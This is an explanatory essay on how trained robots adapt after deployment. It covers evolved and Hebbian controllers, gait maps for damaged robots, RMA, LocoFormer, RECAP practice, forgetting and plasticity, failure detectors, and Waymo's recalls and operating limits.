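Robots with fixed controllers typically drove in loops that suited the shape of the original arena, much as Lucidarme's controllers suited their rooms. The adaptive robot headed for the switch and then the lamp, and its connections changed as it moved between them. When the researchers froze the connections, even at their average strengths, the robot never completed the task.

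The genomes also differed in length, which complicates the comparison. The adaptive network's genome was 60 bits long, because all connections into a neuron shared one rule, while the fixed network's was 720. A longer search might have found better fixed controllers. Urzelai and Floreano also do not call their results "learning". They had no evidence that the robot gained new skills, and its ability to find the switch disappeared once the lamp was on.

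Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, evolved the connection strengths in the usual way and added Hebbian changes only when the robot was in use. After each task, the robot returned to its evolved strengths. The rate of change was

$$N_e = N \times \max(0.2, F)$$

where *F* is the robot's current fitness and *N* a number the researchers set by hand. Connections therefore change faster while the robot is doing well. In a simulated T-shaped maze, the fixed controller crashed when the researchers added two or four obstacles, while the version with Hebbian changes reached the goal each time.

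The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers did only one run for each direction and condition. They also had to choose *N* separately for each experiment, and the value for a change in lighting was more than 100 times the one for obstacles. With the higher value, the robot failed in the bright light in which it had evolved. In dim light it reportedly succeeded, but its two final position errors match those of the fixed controller in bright light to four decimal places, which may be a copying mistake. The fitness score also included the distance to the goal, which a simulator can supply but a robot in an unfamiliar building may not be able to measure.

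### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

A robot that loses a leg can't wait for hundreds of new generations. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, therefore did most of the searching before deployment. They call the method intelligent trial and error, and tested it on a six-legged robot:

1. The designers choose a few numbers that describe a behaviour. For walking, these were the shares of time that each of the six legs touched the ground, rounded to steps of 25%.
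2. In simulation, the evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites makes a randomly altered copy of a stored gait and measures its speed and leg use. It keeps the new gait if this is the fastest so far with that pattern of leg use.
3. The algorithm repeats this 40 million times, which took about two weeks on one computer. The result is a map of varied gaits with their simulated speeds.
4. When the physical robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its real speed.
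5. The robot corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until a gait achieves more than 90% of the best speed that the map still predicts.

Five possible values for each of six legs give 15,625 patterns, and the map held about 13,000 gaits. Without the map, the robot would have to search over the 36 settings that define a gait. Cully and colleagues tried that with a standard search method, which found no working gait.

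Step 5 is what keeps the number of trials small. If the measurements are exact and the robot has tried only one gait, *χ*, the new prediction for any gait *x* is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\big[m - P(\chi)\big]$$

*P* is the speed in simulation, *m* is the measured speed, and *k* is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, gait A should reach 0.30 metres per second but manages only 0.05 because it relies on a broken leg. Gait B uses the legs in almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.8, so its predicted speed falls from 0.29 to 0.09. Gait C hardly uses the broken leg and has a similarity to A of 0.1, so its predicted speed falls only from 0.25 to 0.225. The robot can then skip B and try C. The full method also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain.

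The table gives median speeds in metres per second. The comparison is with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

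The robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover from the four kinds of damage. In 90% of cases, it took between 24 and 134 seconds. Cully and colleagues ran each condition 40 times, so their evidence is far better than that from most tests on physical robots. A robot arm with broken joints also recovered in under two minutes in all 14 conditions they tried.

The robot never identified which leg was broken, and the simulations that produced the map included no damage. The designers had to foresee which kinds of variation in walking would be useful, but not the injuries. They also gave the robot a camera to measure its speed, which served as a simple and reliable score. A robot loading a dishwasher has no comparable single measure of success, and it could break a wine glass in each of eight trials.

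### Inferring the ground from the last half-second

Even a minute of trial and error is too slow for a robot that has just stepped on oil. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot to adjust within a fraction of a second. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. The training takes place in simulation, where the computer knows the friction, the load, the strength of the motors and the height of the ground. These make up a list *e* of 17 numbers, which one network compresses to a list *z* of eight. The walking controller *π* receives *z* along with its usual inputs:

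$$z = \mu(e), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z)$$

Here *x* is the state of the robot's body and *a* the command to its joints. On a real floor nobody can supply *e*, so a further network *φ* learns to estimate *z* from the last 50 states and commands:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1}, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This works because the same command moves a leg differently on oil, on foam or under a heavy load. *φ* trains on walks in which the controller used *φ*'s own imperfect estimates, a precaution similar to DAgger's. After training, all the connection strengths stay fixed, and *φ* updates only the eight numbers, ten times a second.

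Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with conditions that kept changing and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adjust *z* by trial and error in the test environment | 41.7% |
| Estimate the 17 physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Domain randomisation, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Controller that receives the true *z* | 76.2% |

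Perfect knowledge of the conditions would have improved on domain randomisation, and RMA achieved about 80% of that improvement. Trial and error did worst because conditions changed again before the robot could adapt. Estimating the physical quantities also did badly, probably because different combinations of them can affect the robot's movement in the same way. For instance, a heavy load and weak motors both make a leg rise more slowly, and the controller can respond without identifying which is the cause.

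With plastic wrapped around its feet, the physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, although the loads in simulation had gone no higher than 6 kilograms. With the estimating network switched off, it mostly stayed upright under loads above 8 kilograms but didn't move forward. It walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had included no stairs. Most indoor figures come from only five trials. Kumar and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes fell after sudden drops because it had no camera.

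RMA soon spread beyond four-legged robots. *DexFormer* (2026) lists versions for two-legged robots, for arms and for hands that rotate objects. Its own controller has no separate estimating network. It was trained on many randomly generated hands, and can operate hands it was not trained on by using their recent movements.

### Longer memories

Half a second of memory may be too little for a controller to detect that its robot has lost a leg. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) gave a single walking controller up to about 18 seconds of memory and trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. During training, a robot that fell could try again without losing its memory of the fall. The reward covered all the attempts together, so a clumsy first attempt could increase the total reward if it improved the later ones.

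The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. They scored each robot from 0 to 1 on the distance it covered towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 without time to adjust, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot separately. A version that received a description of the robot's body but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, five seconds of practice raised LocoFormer's score from 0.87 to 0.96.

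On real robots, the same controller coped with changes that were absent from its training. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then began swinging its thighs widely and moved off. A robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations, so it isn't clear how often such recoveries happen.

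Robots don't always need a long memory to adapt. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to estimate a robot's load and how far each joint can move. It needed only 0.4 seconds of movement to detect a change in either. Accuracy peaked with about one second of history, and longer histories brought little benefit or even reduced it. With these estimates, a real robot kept walking with one leg locked or with a 5-kilogram load, while controllers without them failed. This fast adaptation required the designers to name in advance the quantities that might change, whereas LocoFormer's designers never listed amputation. The two methods have not had a common test on physical robots, so it is hard to compare their reliability.

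Memory helps with handling objects too. Controllers trained by imitation usually receive only a short history. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues note in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) that these controllers can keep repeating the same failing movement. If the scene looks the same after a failed grasp, a controller without memory receives the same input and is likely to repeat the movement. Earlier researchers had reported that longer histories make imitation unreliable, but Agarwal and colleagues found the problem less severe than claimed.

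*MEM* (2026) added memory to π0.6, a successor of π0.5. After a failure, the robot could change the height of its grasp or try opening a door in the other direction, whereas a version without memory got stuck. The researchers taught it to do this by having a person demonstrate the correction when the robot failed, then training the network on the correction together with its memory of the failed attempt. The experiment shows that a VLA can learn to change its approach after a mistake, but not that it will do so for kinds of mistake nobody has corrected.

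Language models can keep a written record of their attempts instead. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) used general models to control a robot and kept their earlier observations, actions, intentions and results in their text and image input. This memory improved the performance of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on all the tasks tested, without changing its parameters.

### Practice with pre-trained robot models

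Memory is limited in length, and a frozen network can use it only in ways that training has prepared. For lasting improvement, engineers can train the network further on the robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, did this with a VLA from Physical Intelligence, using a method called RECAP:

1. The robot attempts the task repeatedly. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
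2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many more steps the robot needs to finish.
3. The computer uses these predictions to judge whether each action helped.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label on each action that reads "positive" or "negative". In use, it receives the positive label and so produces the better kind of action.

An action's advantage is the number of steps it saves. If *s* is the predicted number of steps left before a series of *N* steps and *s′* the number left afterwards, it is

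$$A = s - s' - N$$

Suppose the robot is 100 steps from finishing a coffee. If 10 steps later it has 80 left, the advantage is +10. If it has instead knocked over the cup and has 150 left, the advantage is −60. The robot can therefore learn from part of a failed attempt, because the actions before the accident may still have a positive advantage.

The researchers tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. One round of practice was often enough for a significant improvement. In longer demonstrations after training, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

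Experiments with smaller networks give a better idea of how long robots need to practise. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on delicate tasks such as assembling electronics, with a person stepping in to correct them. The arms succeeded almost every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, but each controller learned only one task.

RECAP clearly weakens the claim that trained robots improve little after deployment. But the gains were measured on tasks the robot had practised, mostly at a fixed workstation. They don't show how fast it would recover in a home where its first attempts went badly. Engineers, rather than the robot, also ran the training between rounds.

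### Scores and damage

All of these methods except Hebbian rules without a score need a way to tell good behaviour from bad, either during use or in the training beforehand. A legged robot can do this by measuring its speed. For coffee and laundry, Amin and colleagues relied on people to judge every attempt, which is practical at a company's test site but harder in thousands of homes. Their prediction network could in principle make some of these judgements, but it learned from human labels in familiar settings, so it might fail in an unfamiliar kitchen as easily as the controller does.

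A score also has to distinguish improvement from one lucky attempt. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) proposes tests in which an object's hidden properties stay the same over several attempts. In one test, the robot gets six attempts to push an object into a target area, and passes only if the last three all succeed. This measures learning during use more directly than an average over all six, which would penalise the early mistakes the robot needs to make to learn.

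Trials can also damage the robot or its surroundings. Kumar and colleagues argue that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impossible to collect on rocky ground, because an unprepared robot would fall too often. They stopped their own experiments early when a method failed badly, to protect the hardware. But the danger depends on the task. In 2022, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine had a real four-legged robot learn to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes.

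*TTT-Parkour* (2026) moves the risky practice back into simulation. A humanoid's depth camera captures the obstacles ahead, software turns the images into a simulated copy, and the controller trains on this copy before the robot tries the real course. The process takes about ten minutes for most of the courses tested, which included narrow beams and stakes. It suits rigid obstacles because the simulation mainly has to reproduce their shape. Simulating a kitchen would also require the weight of the pans and the stiffness of the drawers, which a camera can't measure.

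### Forgetting old skills

A network stores all its skills in the same parameters, so training on one task can damage its performance on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network might have two inputs and two connection strengths, *w*₁ and *w*₂, with an output of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The old task requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), which strengths of 1 and 0 produce. The new task requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 1). Gradient training changes both strengths equally and stops at 2 and 1. The network now gives the correct output for the new task, but its output for the old task has risen from 1 to 2.

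Strengths of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training on the new example alone did nothing to preserve the old answer. If the computer also trains on the old example, which is called replay, it finds the strengths that solve both tasks.

The methods in this section avoid forgetting in different ways. RMA and LocoFormer never change their parameters during use, and Hammami and colleagues restore the evolved parameters after each task. In RECAP, every round of training starts from the original pre-trained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this prevented drift over several rounds. Restarting also means each round produces a specialist in one task, so a robot that needs many skills would have to combine what the specialists have learned.

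Large pre-trained models seem to forget less when they learn new tasks. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that pre-trained image recognisers kept much more of their earlier ability than networks trained from scratch, and that larger models with more pre-training data kept the most. In 2026, Huihan Liu and colleagues reported a similar advantage for vision-language-action models that learned robot tasks one after another. Replaying a small amount of old data was sometimes enough to prevent any loss, and skills that seemed lost came back with a little retraining.

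One plausible reason is that a pre-trained model already has features that suit many tasks, so learning a new task requires smaller changes. But these results mostly cover tasks that researchers retested afterwards. A test with the camera in its usual place would not reveal the kind of loss suspected in the LIBERO-Plus models.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning new tasks, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in 2024. They gave networks thousands of image recognition tasks in a row, each with a new pair of categories. The networks learned the early tasks well but did no better than a linear model on later ones.

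The same group trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. Its performance improved at first and then fell as the changes continued. A household robot also has to adjust to one new floor after another, although it would get far fewer than two million steps of practice on each.

A network can lose its ability to learn partly because many of its units stop responding to their inputs and some connection strengths grow very large. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this loss by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to small random values, which gave the network fresh units to learn with.

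Nobody has yet run a physical robot long enough to find out how soon a large VLA would reach this point. Restarting from the pre-trained model, as RECAP does, limits how much training any one network receives, but engineers must then store all the robot's experience and train on it again in every round. Each round takes longer as that experience accumulates.

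## Where robots are in regular use and how their surroundings are kept familiar

Commercial use tests a robot for longer than most experiments can, because customers stop paying for one that often fails. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assigned each of 14 tasks to one of five stages based on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new environments and objects. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers.

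| Stage in February 2026 | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Separate skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the required skills, fairly reliably | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
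| Pilot | Real use on a limited scale | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production | Commercial use with proven value | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are common in homes, but each does one narrow job.

### Warehouses and homes

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks objects as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help with the few items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee must first move it into place. Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than published measurements.

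These robots handle many kinds of object, so they generalise to some extent. But the company can choose the shelves and lighting and keep them the same for years. In a home, the owner buys new pans and moves the furniture, and wouldn't want to retrain the robot each time. Rivière and Denain found good evidence of transfer to unseen homes only for laundry and tidying. For kitchens, nobody had tested whether a robot could cope with a nearly full dishwasher or with dried food on the plates.

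The tests of Helix 2.5 and ACT-2 in unfamiliar homes have since strengthened the evidence for transfer, especially for laundry. Robots have also learned some difficult tasks sooner than expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he greatly underestimated what robots could do without a sense of touch. But he adds that a person first steers the robot through each task hundreds of times, so these successes are weak evidence of transfer.

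Humanoids in factories also mostly do narrow jobs. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes Agility Robotics' Digit moving materials and Figure's robots working in a BMW plant for more than two years. It presents such deployments as closer to targeted pilots than broad use.

### Limiting the conditions of use

Operators can keep a robot away from conditions it handles badly, monitor it for signs of failure, and have a person ready to help. Driverless taxis are the largest example of all three. Companies and regulators call the conditions in which a car may drive itself its operational design domain, which can include limits on area, road type and weather.

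Waymo needs permission to extend this domain in California. In November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an extension to areas including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the accompanying passenger safety plan in August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. The domain can also shrink at short notice. New state rules allow emergency officials to order a company's cars to leave an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

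A flood in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 led Waymo to narrow its cars' operating domain. An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Ferrell (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* that the water swept the car into a creek. The fault lay in the car's response, since it had recognised the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator, describes an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. From the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions made the cars safer but did not improve how they handled water.

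### Detecting a failure in progress

A robot in a home can't avoid every unfamiliar condition, so researchers build detectors that monitor it as it works. One approach measures how unusual the robot's inputs are. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance between the features the network calculates from its current input and those it calculated from the training data:

$$D(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)}$$

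Here *e* is the current list of features, *μ* is their average in training, and *Σ* describes how they varied together. With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives a distance of 3. This method needs no examples of failure, but a new tablecloth might produce a large distance even if the robot can still clear the table.

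*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network to recognise failure from a vision-language-action model's internal features. The network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. One version assigns 1 to every moment of a failed attempt and 0 to every moment of a successful one, and learns to output a score between 0 and 1. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

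*SAFE* sets the threshold using conformal prediction. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest score from each of 19 successful attempts and set the threshold at the second-highest of these. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th among all 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. The full method lets the threshold change during the attempt, because scores can rise and fall even when the attempt is going well.

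Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful attempts. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 would succeed and 100 would fail. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed failures | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 270 | 5 | 365 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 170 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 50 | 68 |

The middle threshold is best if a missed failure is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but the lowest is best if a missed failure is 20 times as bad, perhaps because the robot handles glass.

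*SAFE* tested its detectors on three robot models in simulation and on a real arm, keeping some tasks out of the detectors' training. It measured how often a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, which would be 50% for guessing. Across the simulated tests, the simpler *SAFE* network averaged 81.4% on familiar tasks and 78.0% on unseen ones. A score based on Mahalanobis distances to earlier successes and failures averaged 80.3% on familiar tasks but only 67.5% on unseen ones. The network therefore carried over to new tasks better than the distance-based score, though on those tasks it would still rank a failed and a successful attempt in the wrong order more than one time in five.

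Conformal prediction in *SAFE* limits false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit both in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes before the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck. In their main tests, both limits held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57 to 71% of the time for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for the alternatives. Detectors are also fitted to examples, so their guarantees weaken in new conditions, when they are most needed.

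### Calling a person

Alarms are useful only if someone can respond. Suppose the robot described in the table moves to an unfamiliar home, where 400 of 1,000 attempts would fail. With the middle threshold and the same detection rates, the number of alarms rises from 170 to 380. An operator may cope with that many from one robot, but a whole fleet can meet the same unfamiliar condition at once.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to proceed. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent more of these requests than Waymo could keep up with, according to a company statement reported by Smart Cities Dive. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, in the same statement, Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals.

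The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted more than 1,500 cars that stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The power cut also disabled mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't reach a remote worker, no matter how many are on duty.

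In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car requests help once every ten hours and each request takes one minute to answer, two people can handle the requests. If a power cut makes every car request help once every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts, which should reduce unnecessary requests.

### Expansion and the safety record

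Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities when California approved its larger operating domain in late 2025, according to CBS News. A year later it had 13 operating areas, five of which had included freeway driving, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In May 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. A service of this size is strong evidence that trained robots can work outside laboratories.

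Waymo claims its cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes alone is misleading because the fleet grew during the year in which accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled.

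But a good average can hide poor performance in rare conditions, as in the table-clearing example at the start. Injury statistics also omit mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone, and several of Waymo's recalls concern such mistakes.

### School buses

US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

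The cars were already programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. This changed the inputs to the old rule, and the software then sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in a bus's way and should move, which was the wrong action. School buses weren't new to the system, so unfamiliar surroundings alone don't explain the failure.

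Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, records that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had requested help at the right moment, but the worker's answer was wrong.

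In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Closed freeway lanes

Road works change the layout of a familiar road overnight. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated the software and made more remote help available, then began resuming the trips on 25 June.

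On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Waymo says neither incident caused a collision or injury.

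The company also recalled cars because of how they handled intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and the car was involved in a collision. This resembles the memory problem of robots that repeat a failed grasp, because the correct action depended on something the car could no longer see.

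The freeway incidents support the claim that trained systems can improve too little after a failure, even when engineers correct them. They don't show how often the cars fail at construction zones, which also depends on how many zones the cars passed safely. Even if a car entered only one closed lane for every 100,000 it avoided, that could still be unacceptable where people are working on the road.

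### Control, human help or generalisation

A robot may succeed in daily use because its surroundings stay familiar, because people help it, or because it generalises widely. Its success rate alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose two delivery robots each complete 99% of their trips, but people help the first on 0.1% of trips and the second on 20%. If every helped trip would otherwise have failed, the first robot would complete 98.9% of trips unaided and the second only 79%.

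How often humans help is therefore essential information, but companies don't always publish it. At the San Francisco hearing on the power cut, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

Operators could test whether a robot generalises widely or relies on a controlled setting by running its controller unchanged in places they had not selected or prepared. Waymo's expansion suggests that much of its cars' driving skill transfers between cities, but the company chooses where it operates and can add maps and change the software before opening a service. Results from the first weeks in each new city, with the same software and a count of all requests for remote help, would be stronger evidence. For a warehouse robot, an equivalent test would be a week in another company's warehouse without new training.
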